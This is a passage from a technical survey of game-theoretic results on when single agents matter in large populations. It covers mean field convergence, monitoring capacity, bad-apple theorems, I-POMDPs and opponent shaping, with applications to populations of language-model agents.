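Lacker (2018), in *On the convergence of closed-loop Nash equilibria to the mean field game limit*, reached the opposite conclusion for a similar game. In both games, each player has its own noise and may react to the whole history of everybody's positions, but Lacker's game ends at a fixed time T. As N grows, approximate equilibria of his finite games can approach only mean field equilibria, defined slightly more broadly so that the population's path can be random. Under additional conditions, mainly monotonicity (roughly, that players don't gain from crowding together), there is only one mean field equilibrium, and all the finite equilibria converge to it. Cardaliaguet and Rainer's game is also monotone, so monotonicity does not explain the difference.

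Lacker's proof compares the game in which nobody deviates with the game in which only player k does. Let ζₖ be the likelihood ratio of the observed positions, that is, how much more probable they are if k deviates than if nobody does. The expected value of any bounded quantity h in the game with the deviation is then E[ζₖh]. Averaged over which player deviates, it is

E[(1/N)·Σζₖ·h]

Each ζₖ has mean 1, and any two of them are uncorrelated because the players' noises are independent. If a deviation changes a player's velocity by at most B, the variance of ζₖ is at most e^(B²T) − 1, so the variance of the average is at most

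(e^(B²T) − 1)/N

For fixed T this goes to zero. The average of the ζₖ approaches 1, and the population behaves, on average over the possible deviators, as if nobody had deviated. The other players might still watch player 1 so closely that its deviation changes the whole population's behavior, but few players can have that much influence at once.

The bound grows exponentially with T, so the argument gives no result for a game without an end. A simpler calculation shows why a deviation is easier to detect in a longer game. If a player on a line adds 0.5 to its velocity while noise spreads its position with a standard deviation of √T, the deviation shifts the player by half a standard deviation at T = 1 and by five at T = 100. With 1,000 players, an alarm that any player can set off needs a threshold of about 4.3 standard deviations to keep the chance of a false alarm near 1%. It would catch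 the deviator about once in 14,000 cases at T = 1 and in about 76% of cases at T = 100.

| Result | Horizon | What players can react to | Noise | Do finite equilibria approach mean field equilibria? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doncel and colleagues, local strategies | Finite or infinite | Own state and time | Not needed | Yes |
| Doncel and colleagues, prisoner's dilemma | Finite (with P) or infinite | Current shares | A defection is unmistakable | Not always |
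| Cardaliaguet and Rainer | Long-run average | Past and present positions | Hides a deviation only for a while | Not always |
| Lacker | Finite | Past and present positions | Hides most deviations until the end | Yes |

Memory alone does not explain the disagreement, since Lacker's players have it too. Cardaliaguet and Rainer's players need memory because a player's position at one moment reveals almost nothing about their strategy. In 2019 it was not known whether equilibria that use only current positions converge in games with a long-run average cost, and Cohen and Zell still described the question as open in 2024.

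The prisoner's dilemma can fail to converge with a fixed end and without memory because it has no noise. A cooperator who keeps choosing C never ends up in D, so one player in D proves that someone deviated. Cardaliaguet and Rainer point out that, for the same reason, Lacker's result cannot extend to players who observe one another's actions directly. Many populations of AI agents allow such direct observation. For example, a public log of who refused to help makes a refusal visible at once, unless false reports are common.

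### What a forecast from the limit can claim

A mean field equilibrium may be only one of many equilibria of the actual population, and the mathematics does not show that it is the most likely one. In the prisoner's dilemma, a modeller who solved only the mean field game would predict that everyone defects, even though the players could cooperate indefinitely. The existence of another equilibrium also does not show that language-model agents would find it, because none of these proofs covers how players learn or agree on a strategy.

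The modeller can still use the limit to find out how wrong the forecast might be. In Cardaliaguet and Rainer's game, e_min and e_max both come from infinite-population problems, so the modeller can compute the whole range of possible costs without solving a finite game. If the range is wide, the outcome depends heavily on what the agents can see and whom they punish.

A modeller who measures the agents' policy, as in the naming game, does not have to guess which equilibrium they play. But the measurement has to include populations with a single deviator. Suppose agents cooperate when 100% of the others do and defect when 90% do. Someone who tested only these two shares and interpolated would expect almost full cooperation at 99.9%, but agents with the strategy from the prisoner's dilemma would all defect.

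## How population size and monitoring decide whether single agents matter

In the prisoner's dilemma where one defection ends all cooperation, cooperation lasts only if nobody defects by accident. When accidents happen, the others have to judge from imperfect evidence whether a particular agent broke the rules, and the same evidence has to cover more agents as the population grows. Economists who study repeated games have worked out roughly how much evidence per agent is needed for single agents to matter.

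### Small players whom everybody can identify

The infinite-population limit can remain valid even when players are not anonymous. Fudenberg, Levine and Pesendorfer (1998), in *When Are Nonanonymous Players Negligible?*, consider one large player facing many small ones, as a platform faces its users. The large player observes each small player separately and could react to any of them individually. The small players still become negligible as their number grows if the large player observes their actions with noise and the number of actions it can choose from stays bounded. The equilibria then converge to those of a game with a continuum of small players.

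A short calculation shows why. Suppose the large player has two actions, and its record of whether a small player cooperated is wrong 10% of the time, independently for each player. Let f be the probability that it takes the first action, given all N records, and let Iᵢ be the average change in f when record i switches from one value to the other. Because the records are independent, each contributes a separate amount vᵢIᵢ² to the variance of f, where vᵢ is the variance of the record. Since f lies between 0 and 1, its variance is at most 1/4, so

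Σvᵢ·Iᵢ² ≤ 1/4

With 10% errors, vᵢ is at least 0.09, so at most 277 records can change the probability by more than 10 percentage points, whether there are 1,000 small players or a million. *Pivotal Players and the Characterization of Influence* (Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky, 2000) proves a tight bound of this kind that also does not depend on N, and shows that simple majority rule maximizes the number of players with influence.

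The calculation fails without noise. If the records are always right and everybody cooperates, vᵢ is zero, and the large player can give every small player full influence by switching actions as soon as one of them defects. The calculation also fails if the large player can fine each small player separately, because it then has 2ᴺ possible combinations of fines. A small player may have a great deal of influence on its own fine even if it has little on anybody else's.

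Pai, Roth and Ullman (2014), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, describe negligible influence as a kind of privacy. A signal is *differentially private* if one player, by changing action, can change the probability of any set of signals only by a small factor plus a small constant. They prove that if the factor and the constant are small enough, given how patient the players are, players always play an approximate equilibrium of the one-round game. A platform that publishes only figures too noisy to expose any one agent therefore removes the threat of punishment that might keep agents cooperating.

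### How much a public signal reveals about each agent

These results hold patience fixed while the population grows. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, let patience, population size and information vary together. Each player's action produces an individual outcome with noise that is independent across players. Every possible outcome has probability at least π, whatever the player does. Everybody sees a public signal that depends only on the outcomes. Each round counts δ times as much as the one before, so players care mainly about the next 1/(1 − δ) rounds or so.

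The *channel capacity* C is the largest amount of information that the signal can carry about all the outcomes of a round. In natural logarithms, one bit is 0.69, and a signal with m possible values carries at most log m. The main result is that if (1 − δ)N/C is large, play in every Nash equilibrium is approximately *myopic*, meaning that players on average do almost what is best for them in the current round alone. More exactly, the average gain from switching to the best action for one round is at most

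ε = √(δ/(1 − δ) · C/N) · κ · ū

where ū is the range of a player's possible payoffs in one round and κ = √2(1 − 2π)/π.

In the proof, a player's action affects the signal only through that player's outcome, so an action can have a large effect only if the signal reveals a lot about the outcome. Because the outcomes are independent, the amounts of information the signal reveals about each one add up to at most C, so the average per player is at most C/N.

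The last step is to bound how strongly future rewards can depend on one action. Suppose the group reviews a player's record every T rounds. Luck makes the number of bad outcomes vary by about √T, so one more bad outcome decides the review with a probability of about 1/√T. The stakes of the review grow in proportion to T, so the incentive in each round grows only like √T. T cannot usefully exceed about 1/(1 − δ). Earlier arguments bounded incentives round by round and led to a condition with (1 − δ)² in place of 1 − δ. At δ = 0.99, that condition requires a population about 100 times as large for the same conclusion.

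For 1,000 agents with δ = 0.99 and two possible outcomes each, (1 − δ)N is 10, and the ratio depends on what the agents learn:

| What everybody learns in each round | C | (1 − δ)N/C |
|---|---|---|
| One bit, such as whether defections exceeded a limit | at most 0.69 | at least 14 |
| The exact number of defections | at most 6.9 | at least 1.4 |
| The outcomes of a random 10% of agents, with names | 69 | 0.14 |
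| The outcomes of all agents, with names | 693 | 0.014 |

The exact number of defections, which gives the empirical distribution of outcomes, has N + 1 possible values. Its capacity C therefore grows no faster than log N, and with a million agents the ratio is at least 720. A log with names has a separate entry for each agent, so C grows in proportion to N and the ratio stays at 0.014. Sugaya and Wolitzky give the rating systems of eBay and Airbnb as examples of such logs. In a very large and noisy population, a modeller can therefore largely ignore punishment if members learn only the share of each outcome, but not necessarily if they learn names.

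These results are asymptotic, though, and a ratio of 14 is not a threshold. With one public bit and 10% noise, the bound ε is about three times the payoff range at N = 1,000, so it doesn't restrict behaviour. It falls to the payoff range at about 8,800 agents and to a tenth of that range at about 880,000. A ratio of 0.014 means that a lack of information is unlikely to prevent cooperation, but it doesn't guarantee that agents will cooperate.

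Since ε is an average, it can also be small when one individual is important. In one of Sugaya and Wolitzky's examples, a single seller chooses between high and low quality, and everybody else decides whether to buy. One bit per round about the seller's quality can keep the seller honest however many buyers there are, because only the seller is tempted to cheat. With many buyers, the average gain from cheating is tiny, even though the seller's own gain is large.

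### Audits and collective punishment

The case of random audits shows that the condition on the ratio is nearly the best possible. Each player's outcome becomes public with probability η in each round, so C is proportional to ηN. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove a folk theorem for this case. If (1 − δ)N·log N/C tends to zero, equilibria exist for nearly all feasible payoffs that are better for everyone than an equilibrium of the one-round game.

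In these equilibria, players divide time into blocks of about 1/(1 − δ) rounds. Each audit changes the audited player's balance of promised rewards, and the players settle the balance in the next block. If a balance becomes extreme, the scheme can no longer motivate that player, and everybody has to change how they play. The probability that a player's balance becomes extreme shrinks exponentially with the number of audits the player expects per block. But any of the N players could reach an extreme balance, so the expected number of audits per player in each block has to grow faster than log N. With η = 10% and δ = 0.99, a player expects 10 audits per block, which is not much more than the 6.9 that log N equals for 1,000 players.

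The group could also ignore names and punish everybody whenever too many outcomes are bad. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that this fails unless 1/(1 − δ) grows exponentially with N, even if everybody can see every outcome. Let F be the probability that the group fails the test by bad luck, and P the probability that one player's outcome decides the result. If a player would gain ν by deviating, a punishment of size τ deters them only if Pτ is at least ν. But Fτ cannot exceed the payoff range ū, because the group is also punished when it fails by bad luck. P/F must therefore be at least ν/ū.

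If the test fails only when the number of bad outcomes is z standard deviations above its mean, P/F in a large group is about z/√(π(1 − π)N). Keeping P/F above ν/ū therefore requires z to grow like √N. The probability of such an extreme result falls like e^(−z²/2), so it falls exponentially with N. The punishment needed to deter anyone then grows exponentially with N, but it can't exceed ū/(1 − δ). With 10% noise and a gain ν of a tenth of the payoff range, adding 5,000 agents to a large population raises the required 1/(1 − δ) more than tenfold.

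If symmetric agents all follow the same rule and respond only to public shares, every punishment is collective in this sense, so the same limit applies.

### Punishment that spreads by contact

Agents can also enforce cooperation without any public signal and without recognizing one another. Kandori (1992) and Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, study contagious punishment: a player who meets a defector starts to defect against everyone. If s is the share of players who still cooperate, a cooperator remains one only if its next partner is also a cooperator, so

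sₜ₊₁ = sₜ²

In a population of 1,000 with one initial defector, about 36% of players still cooperate after 10 rounds, and after 13 rounds the average number of cooperators is below one.

Contagion is an anonymous rule with two states, and the population equation describes it well once defection has spread to a noticeable share of players. But one defector can affect up to 2ᵗ players within t rounds. For any fixed t, the affected share goes to zero as the population grows, as propagation of chaos requires, but after about log₂N rounds it can be most of the population. A forecast that starts from s = 1 misses this spread because a share of exactly 1 never changes.

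Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, compare contagion with a rule under which only the victim retaliates. Contagion sustains cooperation if (1 − δ)·log N is small, while retaliation by the victim requires (1 − δ)N to be small and players to recognize their partners. For N = 1,000 and δ = 0.99, these values are 0.07 and 10. A defector meets a given victim only about once every 1,000 rounds, so after discounting, all their future encounters together count for about a tenth of one encounter today. In the prisoner's dilemma from the last section, defecting gains 1 now and costs 1 at each later encounter with the victim, so the threat of retaliation deters defection only if δ is at least 0.999.

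Ellison's version of contagion still works with small amounts of noise and remains nearly efficient. But he warned that a single "crazy" player who always defected would break it, and that it is implausible to assume everyone in a large population is rational.

### A few agents that always defect

Sugaya and Wolitzky turned this warning into a theorem. They assume a player's payoff depends only on its own action and on how many others choose each action, as when players don't know whom they are facing. Each player may be a "bad apple" that always defects. In a large population, rational players then almost always defect too, no matter how patient they are or how well they can monitor one another.

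Suppose there are n bad apples, and one rational player starts to behave like them. The population now looks as if it had n + 1 bad apples. If the others are unsure of the number, they can hardly tell the difference, so the imitator does about as well as a real bad apple. Bad apples earn more than cooperators, since both face the same random partners. So a rational player gains by imitating them, unless the rational players are already defecting nearly all the time.

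If each player in the same prisoner's dilemma has an independent 1% probability of being a bad apple, the theorem implies that rational players can cooperate in at most about 50% of rounds in a population of 1,000, 5% in one of 100,000 and 1.6% in one of a million. These limits hold for every δ, unlike in the channel-capacity result, where more patience can always compensate for a larger population.

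The argument depends on uncertainty about the number of bad apples. If everybody knew that there were exactly ten, an eleventh defector would reveal that somebody had deviated. It also depends on fairly even matching. For these payoffs, the proof requires the most likely pair to be at most about 1.4 times as likely to meet as the least likely. Agents that choose their partners could easily exceed this limit and leave the bad apples without partners.

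### Defectors whom the others can single out

In *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023), players have symmetric roles but can treat one another as individuals. Cooperation then depends on whether the others can push a defector's payoff below the population average. An action is *population dominant* if whoever takes it always earns more than the average, by at least a fixed multiple of the share of players who act differently. If bad apples take such an action and their number is uncertain, cooperation again collapses in large populations, no matter how well players can monitor one another.

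| Game | Can the others hold a defector below the average? | Cooperation among rational players in a large population |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, partner unknown | No | Collapses |
| Prisoner's dilemma, partner known | Yes, by defecting only against the defector | Possible |
| Public good, voluntary payments to contributors | No | Collapses |
| Public good, fines for those who don't contribute | Yes | Possible |

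The entries marked "possible" assume patient players who see every action. Rational players cooperate in the first round, which reveals that they are rational, and then cooperate with those who did the same.

Payments to contributors fail even though each goes to a particular player. The money only moves from one player to another, and the model assumes that a cent of every dollar is lost on the way, so a player who neither works nor pays stays ahead of the average. A single payer can solve the problem by paying each agent only when it works, provided the payer has enough money and everybody knows the payer is rational.

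Known partners also don't help if cooperation benefits too many bystanders. Suppose that helping costs the helper c, gives the partner b and gives every other player x. One more act of help raises the average payoff by (b − c + (N − 2)x)/N and a bystander's payoff by x. A player who never helps stays ahead of the average if x is larger, which simplifies to

x > (b − c)/2

For b = 3 and c = 1, cooperation collapses in large populations when x exceeds 1. When x is below 1, refusing to help the defector hurts it enough to prevent the collapse.

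### AI agents with a shared log

None of these papers tests AI agents, so any application to them is an inference. The clearest application is to shared logs that record who did what, which let every later partner respond to a defection, not just the victim. With N = 1,000 and δ = 0.99, a defector then risks retaliation in future rounds that together carry the same weight as 99 encounters today, compared with a tenth of an encounter if only the victim remembers. The figure of 99 doesn't depend on N, so a larger population does not make the individual record less important. If the platform publishes only the share of defections, agents can only punish collectively, which becomes ineffective as the population grows.

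An open population of AI agents probably contains a few that always defect, because of a faulty configuration or a hostile operator. If the rest pursue their own payoffs, contagious punishment is unlikely to keep them cooperating, and sanctions against individuals become more important. Lasting cooperation in such a population would suggest that agents track identities but wouldn't prove it, because language models may also help as a result of their training. Some of them helped in the donation game even when they had no record to protect.

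The assumption of independent noise is doubtful for agents that run on the same model, since copies may make the same mistake in the same round. Sugaya and Wolitzky replace C with KC to extend their bound to populations that interact in groups of K, with noise that is independent only between groups. If the errors of all N agents are linked, K equals N, and the population size cancels out of the formula for ε. The bound might then give no more assurance that single agents are negligible among a million copies of one model than in a small group.

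A log also matters only as far as agents read it. If every agent receives the same fixed-length summary, that summary has a fixed number of possible values, so C stays bounded however detailed the full log is. For a given δ, the ratio (1 − δ)N/C then grows with the population, as it does for a single public bit, but starts much lower. Agents that look up their current partner's entry avoid this limit, because different agents read different parts of the log.

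## Reasoning about one particular agent's mind

An agent that looks up its partner can reward or punish it based on a reputation that summarizes its past. The agent can also model the partner's beliefs, aims or way of learning to predict how it will respond to something new. The best choice against that particular partner can differ from the best choice against the population.

Suppose two agents meet and each chooses A or B. Both earn 2 if they both choose A, 1 if they both choose B, and nothing if they differ. In the population, 70% choose A. Against a random partner, A earns 1.4 on average and B earns 0.3, so A is better. If the partner is agent 17, who is almost certain to choose B, B is better. Now suppose the two will meet ten times, and agent 17 starts with B and then always repeats its partner's previous choice. Choosing B every time earns 10. Choosing A every time earns nothing in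 the first meeting and 2 in each of the other nine, for a total of 18, so A is better again.

An agent therefore cannot take agent 17's behaviour as given, as a player in a mean field game does with the population's path.

### Beliefs about beliefs

The interactive partially observable Markov decision process (I-POMDP) formalizes this kind of reasoning. In an ordinary POMDP, a planner cannot see the state of the world directly, so it assigns a probability to each possible state, updates these probabilities after every observation and picks the action with the highest expected reward. An I-POMDP adds a model of every other agent to the state. Each model contains that agent's beliefs and its *frame*, which covers what the agent can do, what it can observe and what it wants.

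The beliefs are nested. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the world, a level-1 agent also has beliefs about level-0 models of the others, and so on up to a fixed level. After each round, the planner predicts what the other agent would have done under each possible model, works out what that agent could have observed, and updates the beliefs that the model attributes to it.

Sonu, Chen and Doshi (2017), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning under Anonymity in Agent Populations*, apply the method to police who must divide two troops among three protest sites. If the protests can be in 27 states and each of 20 protesters can have any of ten models, the police would need a probability for each of 27 × 10²⁰ combinations. Sonu and colleagues store a separate distribution for each protester, given the state of the protests, which takes 27 + 20 × 27 × 10 = 5,427 numbers. This assumes that the protesters'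 models are independent once the state is known, much as a population equation assumes that two agents' states are independent. If some protesters coordinate, the police need models of their joint behaviour.

### What the counts discard

The planner also has to consider what the others might do together. With 20 others and three actions each, there are 3²⁰ joint actions, or about 3.5 billion. If only the number of agents taking each action matters, the number of possible count profiles is

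(20 + 2)!/(20! · 2!) = 231

Sonu and colleagues call the condition that allows this *frame-action anonymity*. If agents with the same frame swap actions, the probabilities of the planner's reward, its observations and the next state of the world stay the same. For example, the police need to know how many peaceful and how many disruptive protesters are at a site, but not which individuals are there.

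The counts don't record who did what. The profile "12 stay, 5 leave, 3 move to another site" is consistent with about 7 million different joint actions. If the others will go home only when protester 4 does, the police need to know which of the three groups protester 4 is in, which the profile doesn't show. The planner may still have a different model of each protester, which helps it predict the counts, but it cannot represent a consequence that depends on which protester of a given frame acted.

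Separate frames restore some of this information but increase the number of profiles. With one frame for ten peaceful protesters and another for ten disruptive ones, there are 66² = 4,356 profiles. If every protester has its own frame, there are 3²⁰ again.

When anonymity holds, using it makes planning much faster. The original method took 2,480 seconds to compute a three-step plan with five protesters. Using counts reduced this to 24 seconds, and also ignoring actions that could not affect a given site reduced it to 18. All three versions had the same expected reward, as they must when identities don't affect the outcome. Using a search that skips unpromising plans, Sonu and colleagues computed a four-step plan for 2,000 protesters in just under six hours, whereas the original method was impractical for more than five.

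### Influencing how another agent learns

In *opponent shaping*, an agent uses a model of how another agent learns to steer what it learns. The best-known method is LOLA, from *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017). Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the settings that determine how two agents behave, and V₁ and V₂ their expected rewards. An ordinary learner adjusts its own settings to increase its own reward and treats the other agent as fixed. A LOLA agent assumes that agent 2 is such a learner and is about to take the step

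Δθ₂ = α · ∂V₂/∂θ₂

where α is the learning rate. It then maximizes V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its reward after that step. Because Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, the agent can differentiate through it. If each agent has a single setting, agent 1 changes θ₁ in proportion to

∂V₁/∂θ₁ + α · (∂V₁/∂θ₂) · (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)

The first term is the ordinary gradient. The second multiplies how much a change in θ₂ benefits agent 1 by how much θ₁ affects agent 2's learning step. With this second term, LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where ordinary learners end up defecting.

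A LOLA agent's model of the other agent is only one level deep. When two LOLA agents meet, each wrongly assumes the other is an ordinary learner. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant", because each expects to shape the other without having to adapt itself.

### One target in a large population

The same calculation gives an agent's influence in a population of N. Suppose that an agent's reward is its average over encounters with single partners, and that all agents have equally many encounters. Let wⱼ be the share of agent j's encounters that are with agent 1, and let cⱼ measure how strongly agent 1's behaviour in those encounters affects what j gains by changing its own. A small change in θ₁ then changes agent j's learning step by αwⱼcⱼ per unit, and the average learning step in the population by

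(α/N) · Σwⱼcⱼ

The shares wⱼ add up to 1 because agent 1 has no more encounters than anybody else. So if no cⱼ exceeds c in size, agent 1's effect on the average is at most αc/N, however it divides its encounters. In a population of 1,000 with random matching, every wⱼ is about 0.001. If agent 1 instead targets agent 2 by spending half its encounters with that agent, w₂ is 0.5 and agent 1's effect on agent 2 is about 500 times as strong, but its effect on the average is still of order 1/N.

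Agent 1's incentive to shape others also depends on how concentrated its encounters are. It benefits from a change in agent j only when it meets j, so its gain is roughly proportional to the sum of the squared shares of its encounters with each partner. This sum is 1/999 under random matching but about 1/4 if half of the encounters are with one partner. So an agent has little reason to shape a large, well-mixed population but may have good reason to shape a regular partner.

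The bound covers one shaper and one learning step. It also assumes that agents respond smoothly, unlike those in the prisoner's dilemma where one defection ended all cooperation.

### Shaping with three to five players

In *Leading the Pack*, Souly, Willi and colleagues (2023) ran an early test with more than two players. They put a shaping agent among ordinary learners in four games, each with three, four or five players. The learners updated after every episode of 100 choices. The main shaping method, SHAPER, updated only after 1,000 episodes, so it could learn how its behaviour affected the others' learning.

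With three players, SHAPER exploited its co-players in every game. With more players, its success varied, and its group's advantage in total reward over a group of ordinary learners faded. SHAPER had particular difficulty in games that reward cooperation only if most players cooperate. Souly and colleagues conclude that shaping may not work well in the limit of many players.

Their results fit the 1/N argument but don't test it closely. Three group sizes are too few to measure a rate, and adding players also changed the games. In one game, three players had to cooperate whether the group had four members or five. Players choosing at random would reach that number 31% of the time in a group of four and 50% of the time in a group of five, so the larger group had an easier task.

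All four games also base each player's payoff on how many others cooperate. A shaper that defects to punish one player hurts everyone else equally, so it cannot target anyone. The decline in shaping as groups grow is therefore evidence about shaping a group, not a particular partner within it.

A more recent method called Advantage Alignment also works with more than two players. An agent's *advantage* Aᵢ measures how much better its action was than its usual behaviour in the same situation. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version that replaces Aᵢ with a sum over all co-players, which one can rearrange as

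Aᵢ + βγHᵢ · Σⱼ Aⱼ

where Hᵢ is a discounted sum of the agent's own past advantages, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the shaping. The others enter only through the sum of their advantages, so exchanging two of them leaves the formula unchanged. An agent trained this way could still learn to treat named partners differently, but the shaping term itself does not single anyone out.

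### Language models that shape a partner

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, tested shaping with two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. The copies played repeated games with two actions. One copy was an ordinary learner, whose weights changed after every 20 rounds. The shaper's weights changed only after five such episodes, and its prompt included a running count of how often each combination of actions had occurred. The table gives average rewards per round after training:

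| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the partner ended up cooperating almost all the time with a shaper that almost always defected. In the stag hunt, where both players do best by cooperating, the partner benefited as much as the shaper. Garcia Segura and colleagues also gave one ordinary learner a summary of past play, but this alone did not produce effective shaping.

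The influence on the target is clearly not small, but the experiment has only two players, so it can't measure the effect on the average of a larger population. The partner also learned by changing its weights during the interaction. The experiment doesn't cover agents with fixed weights, which can adapt only through their prompt or memory.

Shaping can also help agents defend against exploitation. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that ordinary multi-agent training consistently converged to greedy behaviour in social dilemmas. It uses Advantage Alignment to train language models towards cooperative strategies that are hard to exploit.

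### Considering what others might do without knowing who they are

An agent can reason about other minds without singling anyone out. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, studied groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents whose guesses had to add up to a hidden number. In each round, every agent guessed an integer from 0 to 50. If the sum missed the target, all the agents learned only whether it was too high or too low. They saw neither one another's guesses nor the size of the group.

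Identical agents usually fail. If the target is 87, ten guesses of 8 add up to too little and ten guesses of 9 add up to too much, and the group can alternate between the two forever. The group succeeds if, for example, seven agents guess 9 and three guess 8.

Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three conditions:

- In the plain condition, the prompt gave the rules and recommended a binary search, in which an agent guesses the midpoint of the remaining range.
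- In the persona condition, each agent also received a short biography, drawn from a set of 20.
- In the third condition, agents had a biography and an instruction to think about what others might guess, consider what roles they might be playing and complement the group.

To find lasting roles, Riedl took each guess minus an equal share of the target and used a regression to test whether some agents consistently guessed higher than others or changed their guesses at a different pace. The other measures use *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For any two agents, Riedl split the information that their current guesses give about their next guesses into four parts:

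I = Uᵢ + Uⱼ + R + S

Uᵢ is the information available only from agent i, and Uⱼ is the information available only from agent j. R (redundancy) is available from either agent, and S (synergy) only from both together. For example, if the next round depends on whether two agents both guessed above their equal shares or both guessed below them, the guesses are informative only as a pair.

A second measure concerns the group's error V, the sum of the guesses minus the target:

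I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

where Xₖ,ₜ is agent k's guess at time t, measured from its equal share. A positive value means that the current error predicts the next one better than the individual guesses do when their separate contributions are added up. A third measure, I₃, is the information that three agents' guesses jointly give about the next error.

Short runs can produce such values by chance, so Riedl compared the values with those from shuffled data. The main baseline cuts each run into blocks of two rounds and shuffles the blocks, which breaks longer patterns in time. Another baseline shuffles the guesses among the agents separately in each round. This keeps each round's distribution of guesses but removes any link between an agent's behaviour in one round and the next.

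| Result for GPT-4.1 | Plain | Persona | Persona and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant synergy between pairs | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Group error predicts itself better than its parts do | Yes | Yes | Yes (p = 0.02) |
| I₃ above the shuffled baseline | No | No | Yes |
| Lasting differences between agents | Some | More | Most |

The evidence for the second row is weak in any single group. Only about 3.5% of groups had significant results at the 5% level, fewer than chance would produce, although tests combining all groups were significant. The result for I₃ is much clearer, with a p-value below 10⁻¹³ in the third condition. But three agents gave no more information about the next error than the best pair among them, so Riedl attributes the coordination to pairwise alignment rather than to more complex structure.

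Riedl calls the lasting differences "identity-linked" and argues that agents sharpen them by predicting one another. The prompt could explain part of this more simply, since it tells agents to consider who might guess higher or lower and to complement them. No condition gave agents this instruction without biographies, so the experiment can't show whether the instruction alone would create roles.

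Agents can hold these roles without tracking one another's identities. An agent that always guesses a little high has a persistent trait, but the others cannot find out which agent has it. Each responds only to whether the sum was too high, which follows from the distribution of guesses. The population is therefore anonymous but not homogeneous, and a modeller could handle the roles by adding each agent's tendency to its state. Riedl likewise compares the agents' coupling to a mean field. The agents' written reasoning fits this reading. One agent made a guess about typical members, considering that "others might go for 4 or 5" and that someone else might choose 7 or 8.

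Nor did thinking about others clearly help. The success rate of GPT-4.1 groups did not differ significantly between conditions. Riedl repeated the experiment with other models:

| Model | Plain | Persona | Persona and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% |

Two of the three models succeeded less often with the instruction than with biographies alone. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B solved at most 14% of the tasks in any condition. With about 100 groups per condition, even the 13-point difference for Qwen3 is only borderline significant. Qwen3 also tended to reason in endless loops about what the other agents were doing, until Riedl added a line to the prompt telling it to repeat its last guess if it kept reconsidering. In some of these loops, its reasoning came to treat the other agents as constant,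 which reduces the problem to an ordinary search.

### Telling a model who its partner is

An experimenter can test whether an agent responds to identity by changing only what the agent knows about its partner. Long and Teplica (2025) did this in *The AI in the Mirror*, using a public goods game between two models. In each of 20 rounds, each model receives 10 points and decides how many to put into a common pool. The pool is multiplied by 1.6 and split equally between them. A contributed point returns only 0.8 points to its contributor, but each model ends the round with 16 points if both contribute everything and 10 if neither contributes.

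GPT-4o played against Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick against Qwen3 235B. The prompt told each model either that it was playing "another AI agent" or, falsely, that it was playing a model with its own name. It could also tell the model to prioritize collective welfare or its own payoff. In a second version, Long and Teplica reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the rules in each round and no longer asked for reasoning. The table shows how many more points per round models contributed when they believed they were facing their namesake:

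| Model | Both collective, first version | Both selfish, first version | Both collective, second version | Both selfish, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | +3.0 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | +3.3 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +2.0 | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.8 | +2.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 |

In the first version, the name made cooperative models less generous and selfish ones more generous. Long and Teplica write at one point that contributions fell in the selfish pairing too, which contradicts their figures. In the second version, most of the effect disappeared. Long and Teplica had changed three things at once, so we can't tell which one mattered. Repeating the partner's name in every round may have made the models suspicious, since Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes commented on the reminders.

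The label can therefore change behaviour, but the size and even the direction of the change depend on the rest of the prompt. A model name also identifies a type of agent rather than an individual. If agents respond only to such names, one class per model is enough for a population equation. A test of targeted theory of mind would have to give the agent two partners of the same type with different histories or beliefs.

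### Shallow reasoning and large groups

Evidence is mixed on whether language models reason about particular others deeply enough for any of this to matter. Qwen3's loops and the fragile effect of names suggest that they don't. But *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) fitted short programs to the choices that people and language models made in games, and the program for Gemini 2.5 Pro modelled its opponent in a more sophisticated way than the one for humans.

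But whether a population is anonymous doesn't depend on how deeply its agents reason. Tit-for-tat breaks anonymity without any theory of mind, and an agent can reason through many levels about what a typical member believes about other typical members and still respond only to the shares.

The reply is stronger in large groups. Under random matching, an agent that can model only five others will rarely meet any of them, just as it rarely meets a partner it remembers. If it can choose its partners, it can keep returning to the few it understands. It is unknown whether language models would do this in large groups. The shaping experiment had only two players, and the agents in Riedl's groups could not identify one another. One could test this by giving the same agents named partners in groups of increasing size and measuring the relationship variance, which is how much of their behaviour depends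 on the particular pair.

The forecast can be wrong when many agents each target a particular other agent, even if each agent's influence on the average is only of order 1/N. Suppose 500 shapers are each permanently paired with an ordinary learner, and all the pairs behave like Garcia Segura and colleagues' pairs in the prisoner's dilemma. The learners almost always cooperate and the shapers almost never do, so the overall cooperation rate is close to 50%. An equation based on how ordinary learners behave with one another would predict almost no cooperation, and a larger population would not reduce the error.

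## How a coordinated group changes a population equation

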